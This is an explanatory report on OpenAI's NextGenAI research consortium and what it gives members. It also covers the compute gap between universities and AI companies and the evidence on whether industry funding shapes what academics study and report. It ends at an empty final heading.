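# OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium and the debate over industry funding of academic AI research

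## What NextGenAI gives its members and what OpenAI gains

NextGenAI is a research and education consortium that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded in March 2025. Its other members are thirteen universities or university systems, a children's hospital and a public library. OpenAI committed $50 million to support their work, partly in money and partly in use of its models, which it otherwise sells.

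NextGenAI is part of a longer debate over whether universities can rely on AI companies for money and computing power and still choose and report their research freely. Defenders point out that AI research is expensive and that the companies own much of the equipment. Critics worry that the companies gain customers, goodwill and a say in what academics study. Few people have written about NextGenAI itself, so most of the evidence concerns industry funding in general. Announcements by OpenAI and the consortium's members provide more direct evidence of what OpenAI gives and on what conditions.

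### The launch and the three forms of support

In *Introducing NextGenAI* (4 March 2025), OpenAI named the founding members: Caltech, the California State University system, Duke, the University of Georgia, Harvard, Howard, MIT, the University of Michigan, the University of Mississippi, Ohio State, Oxford, Sciences Po in France, Texas A&M, Boston Children's Hospital and the Boston Public Library. The consortium's stated purpose was to "accelerate research breakthroughs and transform education".

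Judging by its examples, OpenAI understood that purpose broadly. Oxford's Bodleian Library would use OpenAI's models to transcribe rare texts, Howard would develop curricula and try to improve university operations, and Texas A&M would train people on its campus to use generative AI responsibly. Other members had scientific projects. Duke, for example, would study where AI helps science most, and a project in Boston would seek faster ways to diagnose rare diseases. Most of this work applies existing models to other fields. The clearest exception is MIT, where OpenAI expected students and faculty to train and fine-tune their own models.

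OpenAI divided the $50 million into research grants, compute funding and API access, but did not say how much went to each. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips called GPUs, that researchers need to train and run AI models. An API, or application programming interface, lets a researcher's software send requests to a company's model over the internet, and researchers normally pay to use it. Jauregui-Volpe explained to Association of American Universities readers in *OpenAI Partners with AAU Members and Other Research Institutions* that API credits are prepaid use. A researcher can spend them only with the company that issued them.

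Credits are therefore tied support, which the recipient can use only on the donor's own products. A cash grant that a laboratory may spend on a student's salary or a rival company's model is untied. The difference matters because the $50 million headline figure combines the two.

The University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* gives the most useful public account of how OpenAI's contributions fit together. OpenAI supplies the university with API credits, which can be spent only on OpenAI's services. It also provides money for high-performance computing, which the university can buy from any provider, and research grants, which the university awards to its faculty. Michael Wellman, the computer scientist who leads the partnership at Michigan, said in *U-M joins new OpenAI initiative to advance AI research and education* that the funding would cover all kinds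 of research expenses, including support for students.

So at least two of the three forms of support at Michigan don't have to be spent with OpenAI. A group there could presumably use the computing money to train a model in which OpenAI had no part. Harvard's terms may be narrower. In *OpenAI Donates $50 Million for AI Use in Research at Harvard*, a report for the student newspaper, Chen and Im wrote that Harvard would receive "compute credits" and that researchers spend such credits on OpenAI's platform. If the report is right, Harvard's computing support is restricted to OpenAI's platform while Michigan's is not, though a summary would count both as "compute."

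### Who chooses the projects

A donor can help decide who receives a grant even if the recipient is free to spend it anywhere. The grant-search site Granted AI carries a copy of Michigan's first call for proposals, from spring 2025. Under the procedure it describes, an internal committee of faculty and staff drew up a shortlist and then discussed the finalists with OpenAI's representatives. The final selection was "a joint decision of OpenAI and the U-M review committee". Reviewers were to judge novelty, likely impact, and how well each proposal used the collaboration with OpenAI, including access to its most advanced models. That last criterion would have put researchers with no use for OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, although the call also invited work on the social and economic effects of AI and promised a portfolio covering a broad range of topics.

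According to the University of Oxford's staff guidance, *What the OpenAI collaboration means for you*, the university's AI and Machine Learning Competency Centre would distribute the grants under its own steering group. The grants were for researchers "working on collaborative projects with OpenAI", so the company's interests still affected who was eligible, though it had no seat on the steering group.

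Texas A&M restricted the subject more tightly. In its 2025 call for proposals, *Generative AI Research for Education (GAIRE)*, the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science offered up to ten projects $5,000 each in OpenAI credits and up to $2,000 each in unrestricted funds. At the maximum award, five-sevenths of the funding could be spent only with OpenAI. The institute limited the credits to research related to generative AI literacy and set a one-year limit on all the resources. Its own committee chose the winners. Projects could not use the service to process data covered by federal student-record or health-privacy law, which rules out a fair amount of educational and medical research. The university's terms with OpenAI did protect researchers by preventing the company from training its models on project data.

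These are calls for proposals, not contracts, and they leave open whether OpenAI can review a paper before publication or end its support early. Neither OpenAI nor the consortium's members appear to have published an agreement that would settle those questions.

### How far $50 million goes

The sums that members have announced vary widely. OpenAI never promised to split the money equally, which would give each of the fifteen members about $3.3 million. In *UM Joins International Collective to Advance AI in Education, Research*, the University of Mississippi put its research funding at $50,000, which its National Center of Narrative Intelligence would distribute through a competition. Howard University (2025) reported a $2.25 million grant from OpenAI for AI research and development, forty-five times as much. Howard mentioned the grant alongside its membership but did not state that the money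 came from the consortium's fund, and Mississippi may have received credits on top of its cash. Even with these uncertainties, what members receive clearly differs from campus to campus.

Michigan's first round lies between them. According to a copy of the call for proposals on Granted AI, the university planned to fund five small projects of up to $50,000 each and two medium ones of up to $100,000 each, for a maximum of $450,000, plus computing money and credits. Those limits included university overhead, charged at 56% of direct costs. If that rate applied to the whole budget, a $50,000 award would leave the researcher roughly $32,000, which is not enough to pay most postdoctoral researchers for a year. Granted AI's own summary gives a higher figure, $150,000 per project, so the awards may have grown after the call went out.

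The Oxford Faculty of Law's notice *Oxford Martin School funding call* described a larger project, a £1 million programme on the impact of generative AI. OpenAI and the Oxford Martin School, a research institute within the university, would each pay half, so OpenAI would be helping to fund research on its own industry's effects. The winning team would also receive API credits and compute funding. At the University of Georgia, winners of a round of campus grants could use OpenAI's latest models through the consortium, according to the university's *UGA awards seed grants to propel interdisciplinary AI research*.

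The cash amounts these members have disclosed add up to less than a tenth of $50 million. The rest could be credits, computing money, grants that members have not announced, or money that OpenAI has yet to spend. The company set no end date in its launch announcement, and Oxford's collaboration runs for five years. The lack of a figure for the tied share is particularly awkward because OpenAI sets the price of its own credits. A dollar of credit may cost the company much less than a dollar to provide, and it has not explained how it counted credits towards the total.

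At the launch, OpenAI said it looked forward to sharing updates, but by early December 2026 it seems to have published no full breakdown of the fund or consortium-wide progress report. Most of the news from that year concerns individual universities. Oxford's call for expressions of interest closed in January, and Howard had planned to open a competition for small research grants at about the same time. In July, OpenAI made its most visible new offer to academics, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which appears to be a separate scheme. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported that it would begin with 10,000 participants.

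### The case for the programme, and the charge of marketing

Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer when the consortium launched, defended it by arguing that several decades of academic work made the field of AI possible and that continued collaboration is necessary if AI is to benefit everyone. On this view, OpenAI is giving back to the institutions whose research it built on.

The universities put more weight on access and on interests they share with OpenAI. John Shaw, Harvard's vice provost for research, told Chen and Im that OpenAI had approached Harvard, and that its plans were "aligned with our interests in advancing AI enabling research". Wellman, at Michigan, valued contact with the people behind some of the most influential work in the field. He also said the partnership complemented others with industry and government. Those other partnerships matter for independence,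 because a university with several backers can more easily do without one. Arthur Lupia, then Michigan's interim vice president for research, pointed to the combination of advanced models and extra money for computing.

John Brownstein, chief innovation officer of Boston Children's Hospital, was drawn to NextGenAI because it offered a new source of funds when federal support was constrained. "Funding from non-traditional players is something that is great to see," he told the Harvard reporters.

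All of these people either run the programme or belong to institutions that benefit from it, so their approval is expected. Their claims about access are still plausible, because a researcher who wants to test a commercial model has to pay for it, and credits cover that cost. Shaw's argument is harder to assess. If Harvard already wanted to do the work, OpenAI's support may not have changed anyone's plans. But shared interests would not protect a study that OpenAI would prefer not to see, so such a study needs some other protection.

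Early press commentary was less favorable. TechSpot, a technology news site, described the fund as an attempt by OpenAI to "repair its tarnished reputation" after accusations that it had exploited writers, journalists and researchers. TechSpot added that OpenAI would encourage participants to use its products, and that making students "AI-fluent", in OpenAI's phrase, would also help its business.

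The charge about reputation is a guess at motive, and TechSpot offered no internal evidence for it. The commercial point is better supported. Credits bring researchers to OpenAI's models, and code written for one company's API takes some effort to move to another's. OpenAI presented NextGenAI as a complement to ChatGPT Edu, the version of its chatbot that it has sold to universities since May 2024.

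OpenAI's research grants and its products are most closely linked at Oxford. On launch day, the Bodleian Libraries announced the grants and a rollout of ChatGPT Edu to 3,000 academics and staff as parts of one five-year collaboration (*Oxford and OpenAI launch collaboration to advance research and education*). Six months later, the university extended ChatGPT Edu to all staff and students. It set out its plans for the joint research programme in the same announcement, *Oxford becomes first UK university to offer ChatGPT Edu* (2025). Oxford also gives its members access to Microsoft's and Google's AI tools, so it is not an exclusive OpenAI customer. But a researcher there could reasonably see the grant and the product as parts of one relationship.

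### California State University as member and customer

The largest sums go from a member to OpenAI. California State University (CSU), the biggest public four-year university system in the United States, belongs to the consortium and also buys ChatGPT Edu for its campuses. EdSource (2026), an education news outlet, reported that CSU paid $17 million for an 18-month subscription and then agreed to pay $13 million a year for three more years. The total of $56 million is $6 million more than OpenAI committed to all fifteen members combined.

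LAist reported in *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* that, according to public records, CSU had paid roughly $1.9 million for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and another $15 million for 500,000 users over the following year, which matches the reported $17 million after rounding. CSU can cancel the renewed contract each year with advance notice. Its total spending will reach about $30 million by the end of the first renewed year, and $56 million only if it stays for all three.

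CSU gets a service in return for its subscription payments. The renewal allows for 675,000 users, or about $19 per user a year, down from $30 under the main part of the first contract. The amount CSU receives from NextGenAI is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the net flow between CSU and OpenAI. The order of events also does not suggest that research support led CSU to sign the contract. CSU's leaders were discussing a partnership with OpenAI in December 2024 and announced it in February 2025, a month before OpenAI announced the consortium.

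Critics have a stronger case against how CSU made the purchase. NPR obtained a December 2024 planning document, quoted in *This big university system is embracing AI*, in which university leaders called the potential partnership "a huge branding" opportunity. The system then awarded the first contract without competitive bids. Ed Clark, its chief information officer, told NPR that OpenAI was the most cost-effective way to reach more than half a million people. Both sides seem to have seen some publicity value in the deal, but TechSpot's account doesn't mention the university's interest in publicity.

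In CSU's autumn 2025 survey, which had more than 94,000 respondents, about 84% of students said they used ChatGPT. Only around a quarter of those used the version that CSU pays for, and the great majority used the free one. Most had evidently found ChatGPT without the university's help. The contract may still give OpenAI steady income and build a habit that graduates carry into work. Under the renewed contract, students can keep their access for up to a year after they leave.

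Faculty at CSU disagree about whether the money is well spent. In January 2026 opponents delivered a petition against renewing the subscription. Martha Kenney of San Francisco State, who co-wrote it, argued that general-purpose chatbots are poorly suited to a university's work and that CSU should not buy one while it faces $144 million in budget cuts. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State answered that without the subscription some students would have only the limited free version, and everyone's data would be less secure. CSU says that its advisory committee of students, faculty and staff unanimously recommended renewal. The dispute is about teaching, safety and cost, has little to do with the independence of research, and would exist without NextGenAI.

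Similar objections have since arisen at the University of California, a separate system that is not a member of the consortium. It signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, at a cost of $1.2 million. *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (Daily Bruin, 2026) reported that the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, learned of the final decision an hour before the public did. Susannah Scott, who chairs the Senate's council, wrote that professors held differing views of the deal but shared a concern about how the university had reached it.

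## The gap in computing power between universities and companies

Much of the case for a programme like NextGenAI rests on the compute divide, the gap between the computing power available to company researchers and to university researchers. Researchers need different things from large AI models, so how much a programme helps them depends on its mix of cash, credits and chips. OpenAI's support meets only some of these needs.

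### Three kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is using a company's model through its API. This is enough for transcribing old books, sorting thousands of interview transcripts, or testing whether a chatbot gives men and women different advice.

Other work requires researchers to train their own model or fine-tune one, which means continuing an existing model's training on new examples. Pre-training, or training a model from scratch, takes the most compute, but it also lets researchers change one ingredient at a time and see what difference it makes. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers at first credited CLIP's success to the mathematical objective used to train it. Controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit, but by the paper's count, those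 experiments took three years to arrive.

A third group wants to inspect a finished model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. A researcher who has them can trace what happens inside the model when it makes a mistake, or change some of the numbers and watch the effect. Companies that sell access through an API usually don't release the weights. In *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, Gil and Jha (2024) observed that with paid services such as GPT-4 "the models themselves are unavailable", and that this limits the research these services can support.

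With API access alone, a researcher can show that a model behaves badly but usually can't establish why, because the cause may lie in weights or training data the researcher can't see. No one outside the company can remove the suspect data and retrain the model. The company can also change or retire the model after a study appears, which makes the study hard to replicate.

NextGenAI provides credits for using OpenAI's API, and its computing funds can pay for training models, at least at Michigan. Neither OpenAI nor the members have announced any arrangement for researchers to inspect the internals of OpenAI's leading models. Researchers can inspect open-weight models without a consortium, since developers publish them for anyone to download. OpenAI separately offers free ChatGPT access, which it now says covers 100,000 academic researchers, but this only lets them use the models.

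### How large the gap is

People who worry about the compute divide argue that universities have far less compute than companies and that important research needs a lot of it. As a result, they say, academics lose the ability to contribute to the field and to check what companies claim about their models.

Universities almost certainly have less computing power than companies. In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about the computing power they could use for a single project. The typical answer was four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud, partly because of the price. A machine with eight A100s, a common data-centre GPU, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving an equivalent machine from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with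 their institution's equipment at three out of five or lower. Several complained of long waits, and one reported waiting up to two or three days.

The survey was small, and the team recruited through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more likely to answer. Other data also point to a gap, however. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for computing use in their time, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. The paper also compared the hardware described in 2,333 papers from a leading AI conference in 2021. Groups with industry authors reported equipment about five times as powerful as other groups did.

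The newest figures suggest that the gap has grown since then. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that companies made nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia that year. For academic hardware, the paper still relies on the 2024 survey, and a newer one is badly needed. Company spending is easier to track. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of NextGenAI's $50 million in about half a day.

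University hardware has become much faster, but companies have pulled further ahead. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compiles the GPU set-ups reported in papers on language processing. The median set-up could perform about 91 trillion calculations a second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, roughly the capacity of four A100s. That is a nearly fourteenfold increase, though the sample includes some company authors. The compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to Allen and Taufer, and five years of such growth would multiply it about 4,000 times. Dividing one growth rate by the other doesn't give the size of the gap, because the first is for a machine's speed and the second is for the total work in a training run.

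Computing power also varies widely among universities. A professor at a liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had four consumer-grade GPUs in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a respondent in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share thousands of the newest chips. In the United States, Allen and Taufer found that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at leading research universities in states that traditionally receive little federal research money, compared with $14.9 million at those in other states. NextGenAI includes one university in such a state, Mississippi, but the research funding announced there is small, and other members such as Harvard, MIT and Caltech were already much better equipped.

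### Whether important research needs the compute

A shortage of computing power matters to science only if it prevents worthwhile work. Two large studies are relevant, and neither finds that more GPUs reliably produce more influential papers.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,889 papers about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. The researchers found these among the 34,828 papers that eight leading AI conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to extract hardware details from each foundation model paper, and asked 229 first authors what hardware they had actually used.

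The median paper used four GPUs, the same as in the 2024 survey. The mean was 46 because a few projects used very large numbers of GPUs. Papers with more GPUs received only modestly more citations, though the link was stronger when the team measured calculations per second, which accounts for chip speed. Only one of the conferences publishes its rejected papers. Those papers had used somewhat less compute on average than the accepted ones, but the two groups looked very similar overall. Hao and colleagues nonetheless concluded that abundant compute makes publication in a top venue more likely. Their comparison with 613 rejected or withdrawn papers from one conference is weak evidence for that conclusion.

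The data also have large gaps. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs its authors had used. Where the team could compare a paper with its author's account, 46% of authors reported using more GPUs than the paper mentioned. Some of the additional GPUs were apparently used for unpublished experiments.

Chen and colleagues studied 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they estimated GPU capacity by multiplying the number of GPUs in its largest set-up by the chip's theoretical top speed. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers had 84–90% of the reported GPU capacity but only 27–32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these best-equipped papers were among the most cited tenth of papers, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

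In a comparison of 2,194 papers that controlled for year, conference, topic and team size, ten times as much GPU capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 places in a citation ranking of 100 papers. GPU capacity explained less than 0.5% of the variation in that ranking. In a second ranking, based on a broader database, the rise was only 1.3 places and could have been due to chance.

These findings don't prove that universities have enough computing power, mainly because both studies rely on papers that were written and so miss the experiments that were abandoned. A group that lacks the GPUs for an experiment will usually drop the idea and study something that needs less computing power, and the resulting paper may do perfectly well. Gil and Jha's workshop participants described academics steering their research towards whatever their equipment could handle.

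Chen and colleagues' data also cover a narrow range of equipment. In 2025, fewer than 12% of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more, so the results provide little evidence about what a university could do with a thousand. Citations are an imperfect measure of importance too, because a careful check of a company's claim may get few citations and still matter a great deal.

The positive part of the correlation is just as hard to interpret. Laboratories with many GPUs tend to have well-known researchers, skilled engineers and company partners, all of which may bring citations. When Chen and colleagues controlled for authors' and institutions' past records, the 3.1-place advantage in that smaller sample fell to 2.7. They don't claim that compute caused the remaining advantage.

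How much computing power researchers need depends on the kind of study. Among the papers that Hao and colleagues classified, only those on pre-training, about 13% of the total, used significantly more GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how well university hardware can handle pre-training. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. The team estimated that, with efficient settings, four A100 GPUs could reproduce it in 18 days. A version nearly seven times larger would take an estimated 170 days, longer than almost any academic could keep the machines. Both models are far smaller than today's leading systems.

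The second step of the argument therefore holds for research on how large models learn, but not for much other research. Gil and Jha wanted far more public investment in computing, but they also reported that much innovative academic work comes from many projects with small or medium computing needs.

### Contribution and scrutiny

Academics still contribute to the field, but in a different way. About three-quarters of the foundation-model papers in Hao and colleagues' study had a senior author at a university. But Besiroglu and colleagues found that of the 23 new models with more than a billion weights released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone and one from universities alone. They expected academics to do less to advance the techniques behind such models and to work more with models that companies had already built.

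Their own data show that this second role can be valuable. After Google released BERT, an early language model, in 2018, outsiders could download it and study how it worked. The number of papers on BERT and related models at one major conference more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Most of the researchers behind those papers could never have trained such a model themselves.

Outside scrutiny of a model depends on access as well as computing power. Even a laboratory with a thousand GPUs can't look inside a model whose owner keeps the weights private, though four GPUs can be enough to learn something about a model whose weights have been released. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended publicly funded computing, along with outside audits and structured access, under which a company lets approved researchers examine a model on controlled terms. Researchers who want to check a leading company's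 claims may find permission harder to get than equipment. Some academics gain more access to company systems through joint appointments or internships, but Gil and Jha noted that they can't always publish what they learn.

### What $50 million buys

API use has become a larger part of the gap since most of these studies collected their data. Researchers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, programs that use a model to write code and run experiments with little supervision. Chen and colleagues warned that the gap is increasingly about budgets and model access as well as GPU ownership. The case for counting credits as research support is therefore stronger than it would have been a few years ago.

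OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the prices an outside customer would pay. At that rate, NextGenAI's $50 million fund would buy about 20,800 researcher-days. That would supply roughly 83 people for a year of 250 working days, or five or six people at each of the fifteen member institutions. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, gave an upper figure of $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. At that rate, the fund would supply fewer than nine people for a year.

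The sum is only a rough measure. Part of the $50 million is for grants and computing, so less than the full amount is available for model use. Most members' projects also need much less AI than OpenAI's staff do. Transcribing a library's manuscripts, for example, doesn't require a team of coding agents running all day. The $50 million would look more generous if it were spent on hardware. Split into fifteen equal shares of $3.3 million, each share would have bought at least sixteen of the eight-GPU machines in Khandelwal and colleagues' price comparison, before electricity and staff costs. That is far more computing power than researchers who share four GPUs are used to.

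Prices are also falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmark tests had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarized the study in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, using a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam as an example. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on the exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for a tiny fraction of a cent a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

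If prices kept falling at the 13-fold annual rate for a year, work that now costs $2,400 a day would cost about $185 at the same quality, and the same fund would support more than a thousand people instead of 83. This would help members whose projects need only today's level of performance, and it gives universities a reason not to spend all their credits at once.

It helps less for those trying to keep up with the companies. *The Price of Progress* also found that much of the improvement in benchmark scores came from models that cost more to run. OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of coding agents by more than enough to offset the savings. Emberson measured that use in dollars at API prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another month of such growth would cut the 83 people to about 42.

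## Whether company money changes what universities study and report

Company money and computing power let universities run studies they couldn't otherwise afford. This support can also influence which studies researchers choose and what they report. These are separate concerns, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

### Conflict of interest and agenda-setting

A conflict of interest is a financial or professional tie that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, use a definition that requires both a duty to exercise judgement on another's behalf and an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than usual. A professor who reports results to the public has that duty. If the professor also draws a salary from a company that the results affect, there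 is a conflict, even if the report is honest.

Agenda-setting is a funder's influence over which questions researchers study, rather than over the answers they reach. It can happen without a conflict of interest. Suppose an economist drops a project on school meals to apply for a company's grant for research on AI tutors. The company turns her down, but she is now interested in the subject and studies it with public money. The company has changed what she works on even though she has no tie to it.

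A researcher can also have a conflict of interest even though no company influenced his choice of subject. Suppose a chemist who has tested water filters for ten years inherits shares in a firm that makes them. If he declares the shares, readers can treat his results with more caution. The economist has nothing to declare, and a reviewer could check every line of her paper without noticing that the school-meals study is missing.

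### The critics' argument

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), makes the fullest recent case against relying on company support. It first argues that a company has reason to prefer some results to others, because evidence that its product does harm can lead to regulation that reduces profits. It then describes several ways companies can influence the scientific record without anyone committing fraud.

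One way company money can change research is "industrial selection". Researchers differ in their methods and expectations, and a company can fund those whose approach tends to favour its products without interfering in their work. The funded researchers publish more, win promotion and go on to edit journals and review papers. This happened in heart medicine, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. The field as a whole became more favourable to the drugs without any of those scientists having to change a conclusion.

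A company can also fund sound research on causes of a problem other than its own products. Coca-Cola funded work on the link between inactivity and obesity, which is real but draws attention away from sugar. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see a similar pattern in technology. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. Such studies focus more on what users do than on how the companies designed their platforms.

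Technology companies have a further advantage, because they often hold the data that an independent study would need. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing scheme with Facebook, waited almost two years for their data. They had already written several papers when it emerged that the data left out nearly half of the users whose political leanings were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but outsiders had no other source to check the figures against. In a later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". While the study was running, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the journal's reviewers didn't know about.

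This point applies only partly to OpenAI. A researcher with API credits can write a thousand prompts, record the model's answers and publish them without asking the company for a dataset. But a study of how months of ChatGPT use affect students or patients needs records of real conversations, which the researcher would have to get from OpenAI or persuade users to share.

The paper's statistical example shows how much a choice of method can matter, but it gives little reason to think that Meta's interests determined the choice. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient threshold for significance when they reported that Facebook use was good for well-being. A study of what happened when people left the platform before the 2020 election used a stricter one. It estimated a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, which passed the usual test but failed after a correction for the number of outcomes examined.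 The effect would have counted under the lenient threshold. The double standard is real, but the studies date from 2010 and 2024 and were done by different teams, and correcting for many comparisons is good practice.

The best evidence that funding correlates with findings comes from other fields. Drug and device makers' studies routinely report greater effectiveness than independent ones. Lesser and colleagues found in 2007, as cited by Bosten and Kleinberg, that nutrition studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those without industry money to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion. However, a drug trial usually evaluates the sponsor's product, whereas much AI research presents a new method or applies an existing one, and the sponsor may not care which method performs best. The medical comparison is therefore strongest when a company pays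 academics to evaluate something it sells.

Company money may also do some good. Bosten and Kleinberg mention a 2017 study of Italian academics, in which Muscio and colleagues found that research output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves reject "an absolute firewall" between companies and universities. They accept that collaboration gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get and helps their ideas reach products.

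### Why disclosure and peer review may fall short

Companies gain credibility from working with academics because people expect academics to be independent. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that a university's authority depends on its ability to test knowledge independently of political and commercial power. Disclosure is supposed to protect that authority by letting readers see who funded the research.

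Readers can take company funding into account only if researchers disclose it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta's research blog named as recipients of grants or fellowships. In a large index of publications, they found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged the company's funding. The comparison is suggestive at best, since it is between people and papers, and some recipients may have published nothing from their grants. More tellingly, they also found that several researchers named a company as a funder and declared no competing interests in the same paper, apparently because they didn't think of a grant as an interest.

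A clearer example is a 2024 policy article by Bommasani and colleagues, which called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching AI rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of the article's seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't list, including a senior post at Meta and co-founders' roles at several AI firms. A later note disclosed that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the authors or the companies. Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a motive to look for faults, but anyone can check the affiliations. The missing disclosures don't make the article's reasoning wrong, but they did prevent policymakers from taking the ties into account when they read it.

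Peer review has a different weakness because reviewers see only the studies that teams submit. They cannot know about a study that a company declined to support or abandoned after an early look at the results. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, should make it harder to hide a disappointing outcome. But researchers often depart from their plans, and a company that holds the data can examine it before anyone registers anything. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want editors to ask whether the company did this, and journals to penalise authors, reviewers and editors who conceal their ties.

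These remedies would help readers judge a finished paper, but they would do much less about companies' influence over what gets studied. Limiting that influence requires some control over who chooses the projects.

### What counts of papers can show

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured how common company funding is in AI research. They looked for company names in the funding information for 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. This information came from Scopus, a publications database that takes it mainly from papers' acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Governments and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022.

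The true industry share is probably higher. Authors sometimes forget to acknowledge support, and they may not mention free use of a model or a company's computers. The database also contains errors, and one person classified the most frequently named funders by hand. Companies were also publishing more of their work on their own websites and outside conferences, so the fall after 2020 doesn't necessarily mean that they lost interest in research.

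Industry-funded papers received many more citations. By the study's measure, 12% of them had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. These percentages exaggerate the difference. They match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. Industry-funded work had an h5-index of 570, which means that 570 papers from a five-year period had at least 570 citations each. Adding an exact copy of every paper to that group would almost certainly lower its percentage, even though the papers would be no worse, because a higher index requires more citations per paper as well as more papers. The measure therefore favours small groups, and the group with other funding was more than five times as large as the industry-funded group.

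The medians, which give a fairer comparison, were 86 citations for industry-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding, and 10 for unfunded papers. That is still a large gap, but money may not be the cause. Companies can pick strong teams whose work would have attracted attention anyway. They also produce tools that other researchers cite whenever they use them, such as Meta's software library PyTorch. Across all the papers, the correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas took this to mean that funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%.

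Citation counts also can't show whether a paper is biased, since a widely cited paper may be accurate. The study's findings on what industry-funded papers cite are more relevant to whether funders influence research agendas. Gnewuch and Ruas describe these papers as increasingly insular because they cite other industry-funded work two percentage points more than the average for all three groups, but both of the other groups favoured their own kind of paper more strongly. Industry-funded papers also cite slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than those in unfunded papers.

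The range of subjects was a little narrower too. In industry-funded papers, the ten most-cited fields received 77% of citations, compared with 75% in papers with other public or non-profit funding and 72% in unfunded papers. Company money could have drawn researchers towards those fields, but it's equally possible that researchers already working in them applied for it. If companies are steering academic AI research, the effect on citation habits was modest up to 2022, the last year in the data.

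Bosten and Kleinberg instead counted the employers that authors list on their papers. Of 58,687 papers on language processing published since 2000, 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share was below a quarter for most of the period before 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Over the whole period, it was 35% at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, and 18% at workshops.

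Bosten and Kleinberg treat every such paper as having a conflict of interest. This strict rule includes 1,574 papers written entirely by people with company affiliations, whom no reader would mistake for independent academics. It also misses academics who take a company's grant but hold no post there, so many NextGenAI grantees would not count. Bosten and Kleinberg do not suggest that a conflict is harmful "per se", and they acknowledge that companies helped to produce some of the field's most important work. They propose only a compulsory statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper to the field's main conferences, which had no such requirement.

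Neither study can show that NextGenAI has changed a finding, because both use data from before the consortium began and neither compares what researchers concluded with what they would have concluded without company support.

### A diagnosis, a forecast and a product test

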